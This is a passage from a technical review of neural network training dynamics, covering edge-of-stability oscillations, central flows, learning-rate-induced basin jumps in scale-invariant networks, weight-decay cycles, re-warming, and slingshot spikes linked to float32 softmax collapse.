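### How the oscillation limits itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the answer in a term that the parabola leaves out. Suppose the weights are displaced from a reference point θ by a distance x along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

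∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it increases fastest. The first term is the ordinary gradient at the reference point. The second causes the back-and-forth motion, as on a parabola. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from place to place. Gradient descent subtracts the whole expression, so it also takes a small step toward lower sharpness. That step is proportional to x², so it has the same direction on both sides of the oscillation.

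This leads to two coupled equations, one for the displacement x and one for y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

The number α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = |∇S|² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. x grows at every step while y is positive. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and the oscillation shrinks when y becomes negative.

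In this example, η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000. The limit is therefore 200, and ordinary descent adds 1 to the sharpness at each step. The extra loss, x²/η, is the height of the weights above the valley floor. If the sharpness starts at the limit and the displacement starts at 0.001, the equations give the following cycle.

| Step | Size of displacement | Sharpness | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
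| 0 | 0.0010 | 200.0 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 209.9 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0058 | 219.0 | 0.0033 |
| 24 | 0.0119 | 220.5 | 0.0141 |
| 28 | 0.0240 | 213.9 | 0.0576 |
| 31 | 0.0306 | 194.8 | 0.0938 |
| 35 | 0.0146 | 170.8 | 0.0213 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 171.7 | 0.0006 |

The sharpness peaks at step 24, soon after the displacement passes 0.01, the value at which the two forces on the sharpness balance. The displacement keeps growing until the sharpness falls back below 200, around step 31, and then collapses. By step 40 the extra loss is almost gone, and the sharpness is climbing by about 1 per step toward the next cycle.

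Damian and colleagues compare these equations to a predator–prey system, with the oscillation as the predator and the excess sharpness as its prey. In the networks they trained, the cycles settled after a few rounds into a steady oscillation of size √(2α/β), with the sharpness at the limit. Their analysis assumes progressive sharpening and covers only one unstable direction at a time. The feedback also does not always prevent divergence. In one experiment in *Edge Flow* (2026), which develops a continuous-time model of the edge, gradient descent with η = 0.4 diverged within a few steps.

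Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the edge might be an endless series of tiny catapults. The mechanism is similar, but the catapult in the linear model ended far below the limit and stayed there, because nothing in that model pushed the sharpness back up. At the edge, progressive sharpening keeps bringing it back to the limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent starts out too sharp and provably ends with a sharpness just under 2/η.

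### When the oscillation becomes a visible spike

The same feedback can produce a ripple in the loss or a tall spike. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* traces the spikes to a landscape with a "lower-loss-as-sharper" structure, in which the valley narrows as its floor descends. Its example has two weights, a and b:

f(a, b) = (50a + 200)b² − a + 5

Along the valley floor, where b = 0, the loss is 5 − a, so gradient descent increases a. The curvature across the valley is 100a + 400, so it rises by 100 for each unit increase in a. Once the curvature passes 2/η, b oscillates with growing size. The slope in the a direction is 50b² − 1, which becomes positive when |b| exceeds about 0.14. Gradient descent then decreases a, moving back toward the wider part of the valley, and the oscillation dies down. This is the simplest form of self-stabilization, with α = 100 and β = 10,000, so √(2α/β)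 is also about 0.14.

The height of a spike depends both on how the valley narrows and on how small the oscillation is when the sharpness crosses the limit. If the example in the table starts with a displacement of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the oscillation takes longer to become large enough to matter. Meanwhile the sharpness climbs to about 239, and the extra loss then peaks at 0.30, about three times as high as with the larger displacement. A long calm stretch can therefore precede a larger spike. The steady oscillation that Damian and colleagues observed after a few cycles raises the loss without producing separate spikes.

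*Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* reports the same sequence in a small tanh network, a convolutional network and two VGG-11 networks. The loss rose when the sharpness was above 2/η and fell when it was below. The tanh network also recovered from the peak in far fewer steps than it had needed to descend from the same loss early in training. Most of the difference between its output at the peak and after recovery was a slowly varying function of the input, and the paper attributes the fast recovery to networks' tendency to learn such functions first and fastest.

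The paper also suggests that spikes have a lasting effect because they make the neurons within a layer align. In its experiments on a one-dimensional fitting task, both networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one was trained with a small learning rate and the other with a large one. Only the large rate produced a spike. In the network that spiked, the neurons' input weights gathered around a few directions, which made it equivalent to a smaller network, and its output was smoother than the other network's.

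But, as with the Wide ResNets trained at large learning rates, the comparison can't separate the effect of the spike from the effect of the learning rate. Another result in the paper is evidence against the spike being the cause. The neurons became more aligned as the sharpness fell both at a learning rate of 0.03, which gave no spike, and at 0.05, which gave one. Lower sharpness, or whatever lowers it, may align the neurons whether or not the loss spikes.

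### The path with the oscillation averaged out

In the equation for the gradient, the term that drives the oscillation is proportional to x. It cancels over a cycle, because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The sharpness term is proportional to x², which is never negative, so it leaves a steady drift. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the averaged path by

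dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². If the sharpness is to stay at 2/η, σ² can have only one value, 2α/β. With that value, the drift exactly cancels the part of the descent that would raise the sharpness.

Suppose the negative gradient is (3, 4) and sharpness increases only along the second coordinate. The averaged path then moves along (3, 0), and the loss falls at a rate of 9η instead of 25η. In general, the averaged path, which Cohen and Damian's group call the central flow, never raises the loss, but at any given point it descends no faster than gradient flow with the same η. The short-term rises in the loss curve come from the weights bouncing between the valley walls.

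Damian and colleagues had already shown that gradient descent stays close to a path with capped sharpness when one direction is unstable. The central flow extends this to several unstable directions. In a small vision Transformer with η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 2/η around step 2,900 and a second one reached it around step 3,600. With several unstable directions, the individual steps are often chaotic because each oscillation affects the curvature in the other directions. The flow replaces σ² with a covariance matrix that describes the size of the oscillation in every unstable direction. Only one such matrix keeps all the eigenvalues at or below 2/η and confines the oscillation to the directions at the limit. During a stretch with three unstable directions, the flow correctly predicted the average size of the oscillation in each.

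The weights of the real run stayed close to the central flow, while their distance from the gradient flow kept growing. This is the best evidence on whether individual oscillations matter, because the central flow doesn't oscillate. Since a smooth path led to nearly the same weights, the lasting effect of the oscillations must have come mainly from their average size rather than the timing or shape of each one.

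The evidence is weakest for large spikes, which can push the real run off the predicted path and seem to do so more often with cross-entropy loss than with squared error. The prediction also becomes less accurate at large learning rates, and the theory covers only full-batch training. A large spike could therefore still have a lasting effect of its own.

The central flow also separates two effects of raising the learning rate η. The weights move along their path faster, and the path itself changes, but only because the region where the sharpness is below 2/η shrinks.

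### What siblings on and off the edge learn

If the edge changes the path, it may also change what the network learns along the way. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons to tell automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10, using full-batch gradient descent, squared error and a learning rate of η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the stability limit of 2/η, they split the run in two. One run kept the original learning rate and stayed at the edge. The other continued at half the rate, which doubled its limit to 4/η and took it off the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit.

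The researchers tracked four groups of 50 training examples each. Because halving the learning rate also slows training, they compared the siblings at equal values of learning rate times number of steps. The alignment in the table, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the squared cosine of the angle between a group's gradient and the sharpest direction, measured soon after the run reached the edge.

| Group | How the researchers chose or made it | Alignment | Sibling that learned it faster |
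|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | images close to their class average | 0.02 | off the edge |
| Boundary | images whose neighbors come from both classes | 0.09 | off the edge |
| Displaced | images shifted far from the other class | 0.68 | at the edge |
| Mislabeled | typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | at the edge |

The central flow may explain why the effect differs between groups. At the edge of stability, the weights drift toward lower sharpness as well as lower loss. This drift helps groups whose loss it lowers and hurts groups whose loss it raises. Kwag and colleagues directly calculated how much the direction of lower sharpness overlaps with the direction of lower loss for each group. This measure ranked the groups similarly to the simpler alignment measure, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

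The researchers tested this explanation with two controls. In the original experiment, they had moved all the displaced images of a class in the same direction. In the first control, they moved each image equally far, but in a random direction at right angles to the original one. The group's gradient no longer lined up with the sharpest direction, and the difference between the siblings largely disappeared. So a group of unusual examples benefits only if its examples pull the weights in a common direction.

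The other control replaced squared error with cross-entropy, under which an example's gradient shrinks once the network classifies it confidently. The displaced images remained aligned with the sharpest direction, but their gradients became too small to have much effect. Only the mislabeled images, which still had large gradients, were then learned faster at the edge of stability.

The displaced and mislabeled images were artificial, so Kwag and colleagues also looked at the 10,000 training images individually. They measured the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and the alignment of its gradient with the sharpest direction. This correlation was close to zero (−0.11) while the sharpness was still rising, rose to 0.39 at the edge, and turned negative later in training. This shows that unusual images affect the sharpest direction without any artificial shift,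 but only moderately and for a limited time. It doesn't show that the network learned those images faster.

Which group of images benefits depends on the data and the network. With cats and dogs, the boundary images benefited most until the researchers shifted the displaced images further. In a ResNet, the mislabeled images benefited most. The trade-off also weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images from two or three classes, the network learned the displaced images faster at the edge of stability and all other groups faster away from it. With five or ten classes, it learned every group faster away from the edge. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to competition among several sharp directions, so that no group dominates the instability.

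Preliminary evidence suggests that the siblings also differ on new images. In the cat-and-dog task, the sibling at the edge was more resistant than the other to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to cause errors) on boundary images when those images dominated the sharpest direction. The other sibling did better when the displaced images dominated. Both results come from a single random seed. But siblings that branched long after the run had settled at the edge had similar outcomes.

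### A different path, but perhaps the same basin

The learning rate often affects only the speed of training until the sharpness reaches its limit. In many of the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied in 2021, runs with different learning rates followed the gradient flow until each reached its own limit, and separated only then. *Edge Flow* reports the same pattern in loss curves. Past this limit, the distance between gradient descent and the gradient flow grew steadily in Damian and colleagues' experiments. A run at the edge therefore takes a different path from one with a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge, even though each oscillation dies down.

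This difference in path does not settle whether the two runs end in different basins. The central flow and the gradient flow both descend from the point where the sharpness first reaches 2/η, and from there they could stay in one basin or end up separated by a barrier of higher loss. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with cutting the learning rate is consistent with a single basin, because the run moved into sharper regions as soon as the cut raised the limit. But they didn't check for a barrier by measuring the loss on a straight line between a run with the cut and one without it.

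Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the loss barrier between siblings trained on and off the edge. Kwag and colleagues had suitable pairs of networks, but they compared the networks' losses on groups of examples and did not measure the loss at weights interpolated between them. Their results are compatible with a barrier of zero, because networks in one basin can compute different functions, as Lanzillotta and Hofmann found for siblings trained with different batch orders. Curvature can also vary within a basin, as it did along the low-loss lines between siblings that Di Carlo and colleagues branched late in training.

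The missing measurement would take little compute, since one of Kwag and colleagues' 10,000-step runs takes about ten minutes on a single GPU. One sibling run would need a learning rate low enough to keep it away from the edge of stability until training ends, because halving the rate only delays its return to the edge. Full-batch training has no data order to vary, so the control could instead be a third sibling run that stays at the edge after a tiny random change to its weights.

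## Can a larger learning rate push a trained network into a different minimum?

Raising the learning rate η late in training is a more direct test than the edge of stability, because the network is already in a minimum that it could leave. If the increase lowers the stability limit, 2/η, below the sharpness of that minimum, the loss can jump. One team, whose membership partly changes from paper to paper, has measured the barriers that remain after such jumps. Their networks contain normalization layers, which make the size of a training step depend on the length of the weight vector as well as on η.

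### Why the weight norm matters

Batch normalization subtracts the current batch's average from each neuron's input and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Doubling the weights that feed a neuron doubles its input, the average and the standard deviation, so the normalized input stays the same. The loss then depends on the direction of these weights but not on their norm (their length as a vector). Researchers call such weights scale-invariant.

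The norm still affects training. If the loss is the same at θ and at 2θ, the landscape around 2θ is a copy of the one around θ at twice the size, so its slopes are half as steep. In general, the gradient at norm r is 1/r times the gradient at norm 1. A step of a given length also turns a vector of norm r by only 1/r as much. Together, these two effects give an effective learning rate of

η_eff = η/‖θ‖²

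With η = 0.1, the effective learning rate is 0.001 at a weight norm of r = 10 and 0.004 at r = 5. Curvature is also proportional to 1/r², so the stability limit on curvature at the unit-length weights is 2/η_eff.

### Three regimes on a sphere

*Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2022) kept the effective learning rate constant within each run by rescaling the weights to the same norm after every step. It trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, with the last layer frozen so that every trainable weight was scale-invariant. The effective learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 5 across runs.

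At low learning rates, in the "convergence" regime, the loss fell toward zero. At medium rates, in the "chaotic equilibrium" regime, it kept fluctuating around a level well above zero but below that of random guessing. At the highest rates, in the "divergence" regime, the networks did no better than random guessing.

A function of two weights shows why a constant rate can leave the loss stuck at an intermediate level:

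f(x, y) = αx²/(x² + y²)

On the unit circle, the minima are at x = 0 and have a curvature of 2α, so training is stable only if η_eff is below 1/α. Above that rate the weights overshoot, but they can't diverge on a circle, and there is no flatter minimum to settle in. The loss instead approaches ½(α − 1/η_eff). With α = 1 and η_eff = 2, the weights eventually alternate between x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, at a constant loss of 0.25.

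Real networks have many groups of scale-invariant weights, and Kodryan and colleagues modeled this by adding several such functions. Each group is stable only if its squared norm is above η_eff × α. The squared norms must add up to 1, so all the groups can be stable only if η_eff is below 1 divided by the sum of the α values. For α values of 1, 2 and 4, the threshold is 1/7, or about 0.143. The summed function converged at a rate of 0.1, hovered around a fixed level at 0.2 and behaved erratically at 0.5.

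### Barriers after the rate goes up

Kodryan and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates in the convergence regime, using the same initial weights and batch order. Higher rates led to flatter minima and lower test error. The training loss rose to a high barrier on the straight line between solutions from neighboring rates, so the solutions were in different basins. The barriers alone are weak evidence that higher rates make networks jump between basins, since changing a single weight at initialization can also produce a barrier.

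Their next test is better evidence, because it started from networks that had already converged. When they lowered the learning rate and continued training, the loss fell steadily along the line from the old solution to the new one. The same was true after a moderate increase. After a much larger increase, the network followed its previous course for a while, then jumped out of the low-loss region and converged to a flatter one. A noticeable loss barrier separated the old solution from the new one, and such barriers appeared only at rates that had caused a jump. The paper plots the loss along these lines but does not list the barrier heights.

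The stability limit explains why a moderate increase can be harmless. If the sharpness of a minimum is a quarter of 2/η, full-batch training stays stable there until the rate has quadrupled. *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues, 2023) also found instabilities only when the new rate was substantially higher than the old one. The delay before the jump is also expected, because a small oscillation takes time to grow.

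This comes close to the sibling test for a basin hop. The copies start from one trained checkpoint, and only those whose loss jumps end up behind a loss barrier. But those copies also kept training at the higher learning rate after the jump. Returning them to the old rate right after the jump would show whether the jump alone was enough to move them to a different basin.

A high, fluctuating loss doesn't necessarily mean a network is changing basins. Kodryan and colleagues interpolated between checkpoints from the same run in the chaotic equilibrium regime. At low and moderate learning rates within this regime, the loss was much lower midway between two checkpoints than at either one, as expected if the network were bouncing between the walls of one valley. Barriers appeared only at the highest rates, mostly between checkpoints many epochs apart.

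The learning rate during this phase also affected which minima the small convolutional network could reach next. After training on CIFAR-10 at an effective rate of 0.001, it reached similarly flat minima regardless of which convergent rate followed. After training at 0.01, it reached minima ranging from sharp to flat, depending on the convergent rate.

### A narrow band of good starting rates

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) compared such siblings directly in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* In their main experiments, they trained a scale-invariant ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at one of many fixed learning rates. They then trained copies of the network for another 200 epochs, each at a different rate low enough for convergence. Another copy kept the original rate for four more epochs, and they averaged its weights over five checkpoints. They measured barriers in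 classification error on both the training and test images.

The outcome depended on how the first rate compared with the convergence threshold, the highest constant rate at which training still converges.

| Rate in the first stage | Solutions from the lowest and highest second-stage rates |
|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | far apart, with an error barrier between them |
| Just above the threshold | close together and linearly connected |
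| Well above the threshold | farther apart as the first rate rises, with a barrier in training error |
| In the divergence regime | almost at right angles, with a barrier near the level of random guessing |

The top row is the clearest evidence of a basin hop. The two sibling runs start from the same fully trained checkpoint, and the one with the much higher learning rate goes through a catapult and ends behind a barrier. The sibling with the lowest rate stays linearly connected to the averaged copy, which kept the original rate, so training these networks for longer doesn't always produce a barrier.

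When the first-stage rate was just above the threshold, at around 0.001, every second-stage rate led to a solution of about the same quality, with higher test accuracy than any network trained at a constant convergent rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that the first stage finds a basin in the loss landscape and bounces between its walls, and that the second stage then descends to the bottom. If so, the high rate determines the basin before the loss is low.

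Starting with a learning rate well above the threshold and then cutting it sharply produced worse networks. Adding a 200-epoch stage at a rate just above the threshold restored almost all of the lost accuracy. This fits with the network not yet being in a basin when the siblings branched, so barriers between siblings branched from such high-rate training are not evidence that one of them escaped from a basin. Even at these rates, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the networks mostly remained connected in test error, possibly because the test error at one end was already high.

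The first-stage rate also changed what the networks learned. One experiment used a synthetic task with 16 features, any one of which was enough to classify an example correctly. Networks that started at low rates relied on all the features about equally and generalized poorly. Those that started just above the threshold relied much more on one feature than on the rest, and still did after the second stage. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 networks that started just above the threshold did best on test images that contained only medium-scale detail.

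### Would the barriers appear in ordinary training?

Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary ResNet-18, using momentum, weight decay and random image changes, and without constraining the norm. A first-stage rate just above the threshold again gave connected solutions and the best accuracy, about 95% on CIFAR-10. Raising the rate after training at the lowest first-stage rates again produced barriers, but they were small. These networks had not fully converged in the first stage because the image changes made the task harder. A Vision Transformer trained with Adam showed the same general trends, though the advantage of the best starting rates was less clear.

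Interpolation can also exaggerate a barrier in networks with batch normalization. To make predictions after training, such a network usually normalizes with stored averages and standard deviations instead of those of the current batch, and these stored values may not fit a blend of two networks. Suppose a neuron's inputs in two networks are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The input of the half-and-half blend then has a standard deviation of only about 0.71, but averaging the stored values still gives 1, so the normalized signal is too weak. If this happened in ten successive layers, about 3% of the signal's strength would remain. Recomputing the stored values for each blend removes this error.

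Distorted statistics could help explain why only the networks that jumped had barriers in the 2022 experiment, because a jump makes two networks less alike and the distortion tends to grow with that difference. Reordered neurons are another possible cause, though a less likely one for networks trained from the same checkpoint. A convincing repeat of these experiments would recompute the statistics, match the neurons and report the height of any remaining barriers.

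### When weight decay raises the rate by itself

Weight decay can also raise the effective learning rate while η stays constant, because it shrinks the weight norm. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, found that this can repeatedly destabilize training. They trained scale-invariant convolutional networks and ResNet-18s with plain SGD and a constant learning rate.

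Changing the length of a scale-invariant weight vector leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. A gradient step therefore always makes the vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter:

‖θₜ₊₁‖² = (1 − ηκ)²‖θₜ‖² + η²g²/‖θₜ‖²

Here κ is the weight decay strength and g is the size of the gradient at unit norm. The two effects balance when the effective rate is about √(2ηκ)/g. With η = 0.01 and κ = 0.001, this is about 0.0045/g. As the network fits its training data, g becomes small, so the effective rate needed to stop the norm from shrinking becomes large.

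Each cycle starts with a high loss and large gradients, which increase the weight norm and lower the effective rate. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, the gradients fade and weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective rate. At these settings, with 391 steps per epoch, the effective rate would double about every 89 epochs if the gradient were zero. Eventually the steps become so large that the network leaves the low-loss region. The gradients then grow and, because the effective rate is high, quickly increase the weight norm. This lowers the effective rate, stops the divergence and starts a new cycle.

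On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network went through these cycles at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3. Higher rates gave shorter cycles, as the formula predicts, because the norm shrinks at a speed proportional to ηκ. At a rate of 1, the loss stayed high. At 0.001, the norm did not shrink enough within 1,000 epochs to cause a cycle. Full-batch gradient descent also produced the cycles, so they don't require batch noise.

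To test whether the changing norm caused the cycles, Lobacheva and colleagues trained with the norm fixed at its initial value, trying several such values. The cycles disappeared, and training either converged or stayed at a high loss. In a run that had destabilized at epoch 200, fixing the norm at epoch 150 prevented the destabilization, while fixing it at epoch 180 allowed one rise in the loss, after which the run converged and stayed stable.

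### Do successive cycles end in different minima?

Lobacheva and colleagues compared one low-loss checkpoint with later ones from the same run, using two measures. For each measure, they also included an independently trained network for comparison. The first measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The second was the test error of an ensemble, which combines the predictions of two networks. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes, so a lower ensemble error indicates that they compute different functions.

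Within one cycle, the cosine similarity stayed close to 1, and the ensemble was barely better than a single network. After each destabilization, the weights moved farther away and the ensemble improved. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble soon did as well as two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-100, the cosine similarity of the ResNet-18 checkpoints fell only to about 0.5, and their ensemble never quite matched an independent pair. Solutions from neighboring cycles differed substantially, but they were usually more alike than networks trained from separate starting points.

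This is strong evidence that the jumps changed the networks' predictions, because the checkpoints within a cycle serve as a control for ordinary drift. It is weaker evidence that the jumps moved the networks into a different basin, because neither measure detects a loss barrier. Sadrtdinov and colleagues later found indirect evidence of a barrier. Averaging more than ten checkpoints of a ResNet-18 that was cycling on CIFAR-100 gave unstable results, which they attribute to checkpoints from different cycles lying in different low-loss regions.

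Early in training, before the cycles became regular, test error fell after each destabilization and reached a lower level than in the runs with a fixed effective learning rate.

The cycles still occurred when Lobacheva and colleagues added momentum, random image changes and a trainable last layer, and they also occurred with Adam. The image changes delayed the first cycle because the network took longer to fit its data. Ordinary training often ends or lowers the learning rate before a cycle can begin.

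The norm can also settle instead of cycling if the gradients do not fade. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 narrowed to 43,692 weights for a million steps. Its final norm closely followed the balance formula except when both the learning rate and the weight decay were large. The results also suggest that networks explore different regions of weight space when the product of learning rate and weight decay is large, so a high learning rate might move a network to a different region without a distinct loss spike.

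### Raising the rate on purpose

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) "re-warm" the learning rate, meaning they raise it again, to help networks replace what they have already learned. They wanted the rate to be too high for the optimizer to remain stable in its current basin, so that it could jump out.

In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs as training data. At a low learning rate, the network memorized these pairs but failed on the others. Raising the rate to 0.01 made it generalize, even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate. Raising it only to 0.001 did not, and the network's internal activation patterns changed little.

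The same approach helped when training data arrived in two stages. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. Networks that start on a small subset usually end up with worse test accuracy. Re-warming removed this disadvantage when they also kept the weight norm from growing. When they didn't control the norm, the same increase in η changed the networks' features less, as expected if the effective rate was lower.

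The results show that re-warming can lastingly change the function a network computes. They do not show whether it changes the basin, because Lyle and colleagues did not look for a barrier. Their reinforcement learning results also suggest that raising the learning rate repeatedly is not always useful. In Atari games where the agent learned relatively little from each new experience, it usually reached about the same final score however many times the rate rose and fell.

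In one re-warming experiment on a language model, a higher learning rate restored an earlier behavior only temporarily. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) restarted a transformer from step 10,000 at three learning rates and tracked its score on a probe with unfamiliar inputs. At a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, the score reached 0.782 within 1,000 steps, slightly above its best value during the original training. By step 2,000, the score had fallen to 0.28 as the learning rate decayed.

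Most language model schedules leave little opportunity for such a jump late in training. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, describes a typical schedule. The learning rate rose to 0.0025 over the first 6,000 steps, stayed there for 40,000, then dropped to 0.0005 and finally to zero. Kodryan and colleagues' converged networks stayed in the same basin when the rate was lowered.

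The learning rate is more likely to rise again when developers continue training a finished model on new data. In its language model experiments, *FIRE* (2026) lowered the rate to 6 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of the first phase, then raised it tenfold at the start of the second. Other developers avoid a sudden change in the rate. *Thomson* (2026) describes a schedule that lets them extend training without one.

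Continued training can produce a loss spike, but the change of data makes its cause hard to identify. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found a large spike in the first steps of fine-tuning. Higher learning rates made the spike taller but led to a lower final loss, and the paper leaves open whether the spike itself does any harm. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a higher peak learning rate speeds up learning of the new data and raises the loss on the old data. Sometimes the old loss later recovers completely, but after enough initial pre-training it never does. A lasting rise could mean that the network jumped to a different basin, but it could just as easily mean that the network moved along a connected valley toward a better fit to the new data.

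Re-warming may not move language models as far as it moved the image classifiers. Kodryan and colleagues raised the learning rate above any the network had previously been trained at. A language model that returns to its earlier peak rate has already trained at that rate, and may have settled in a region flat enough for training to remain stable. A sibling test on the original data mixture, with only one copy re-warmed, could show whether this is the case.

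## What causes slingshot spikes late in training?

The cycles that Lobacheva and colleagues studied depend on weight decay, which shrinks the weights until training becomes unstable. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found another repeating cycle that occurs without weight decay, long after a network has fitted its training data. They had no satisfactory theory of its cause. Experiments from 2026 trace most of these slingshots to a rounding error in computing the loss.

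### The cycle

In their main example, Thilak and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. It reached high accuracy on its training data by about step 300. They kept training it for hundreds of thousands of steps and tracked the norm of the weights in its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into one score, or logit, for each possible answer.

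The norm alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. While it grew, the training loss stayed low and the features hardly changed. Each growth phase ended abruptly with a loss spike, during which the network misclassified training examples it had already learned and the features changed quickly. Test accuracy often improved around these transitions.

Thilak and colleagues saw the same cycle in vision transformers, convolutional networks, fully connected networks and even deep linear networks. It appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. It did not appear with SGD, even when the transformer trained for three times as many steps. It also did not appear with Adagrad, which divides by a sum of all past squared gradients. That sum never shrinks, so Adagrad's effective learning rate can't rise again when the gradients get smaller.

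The cycles also depended on Adam's small constant ε. On the division task, raising ε above the default of 10⁻⁸ made the cycles rarer, and at 10⁻⁵ they disappeared.

### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues suggested that the last layer's norm grows until the loss surface is too sharply curved for the optimizer, which then abruptly moves the weights to a different region. They supported this by analyzing a simplified Adam, without running averages, on a parabola. For a gradient g, its step is ηg/(|g| + ε). Close to the minimum, g is negligible next to ε, so the step is about ηg/ε and training is stable only if the curvature is below 2ε/η, instead of the usual 2/η. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this limit is 0.00002. With ε = 10⁻⁵ it is 0.02, a thousand times higher, which could explain why the slingshots disappeared. They also measured the curvature along each update and found brief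 peaks where the norm stopped growing.

This evidence doesn't show that curvature starts the spike. A weight on the parabola can't diverge when the curvature exceeds the limit, because the simplified step is never longer than η. The weight ends up alternating between two points, each less than η/2 from the minimum. The measured curvature peaks could also result from the spike, since cross-entropy loss curves more once a network becomes less confident.

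### How float32 loses a gradient

Most of these experiments used float32, a number format with 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighboring float32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adding less than half of that gap to 1 gives exactly 1. Near zero, the gaps are much smaller, and float32 can represent positive numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸.

The standard computation of cross-entropy adds small numbers to 1. For an example whose correct class has the logit z_c, let

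s = sum over the wrong classes j of exp(z_j − z_c)

The network gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + s), and the loss is log(1 + s). The gradient with respect to the correct logit is 1/(1 + s) − 1. When s is tiny, s almost equals the total probability of the wrong classes.

If s is below 2⁻²⁴, float32 rounds 1 + s to 1, so the loss and the correct class's gradient become exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. It occurs once the correct logit's margin over the others, defined as −log s, reaches about 16. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculates the threshold as 24 × ln 2, or 16.6. Some papers give 15.9 because they use the full gap between 1 and the next float32 number instead of half of it.

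For example, if three classes have logits 9, −9 and −9 and the first class is correct, each wrong class contributes e⁻¹⁸ to s.

| Logit | Exact gradient | Gradient in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Each wrong class | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum over all three | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

The wrong classes keep their gradients because the computer calculates e⁻¹⁸ directly and then divides it by 1 + s. Rounding the denominator to 1 barely changes the result.

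Networks reach such margins because they can keep lowering the loss without changing any prediction. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes it more confident and reduces the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that updates to the output layer closely matched the direction that scales up the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

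Prieto and colleagues suspected that zero gradients are linked to slingshots, because they would let Adam's running average of squared gradients decay, and a large update could follow. They left the question open, but noted that Nanda and colleagues had seen slingshots disappear in float64, which has 53 significant bits.

### From the lost gradient to the spike

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the missing gradient could produce the whole cycle. The logit for class k is W_k · h, where h is the example's feature vector and W_k is the last layer's weight vector for that class. The gradient for W_k is h multiplied by the gradient for the logit.

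In exact arithmetic, the logit gradients sum to zero, so gradient steps don't change the average of the class weight vectors, W̄. After softmax collapse, the sum is s, as in the table, and every step pushes W̄ slightly in the direction opposite to h. Over a batch with equal numbers from each class, this moves W̄ away from the average feature vector, h̄.

The features then start to drift too. Moving h along W̄ changes all the logits equally, which has no effect on the probabilities, so exact gradients would not push the features in that direction. But with only the wrong classes' gradients left, training tries to lower the wrong logits and moves the features away from W̄. Since W̄ already points away from h̄, this makes h̄ longer. For K classes, the two updates are

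W̄ₜ₊₁ = W̄ₜ − (ηs/K) h̄ₜ

h̄ₜ₊₁ = h̄ₜ − ηs W̄ₜ

Each vector grows faster as the other gets longer. They end up pointing in opposite directions, and each grows by a factor of 1 + ηs/√K per step. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

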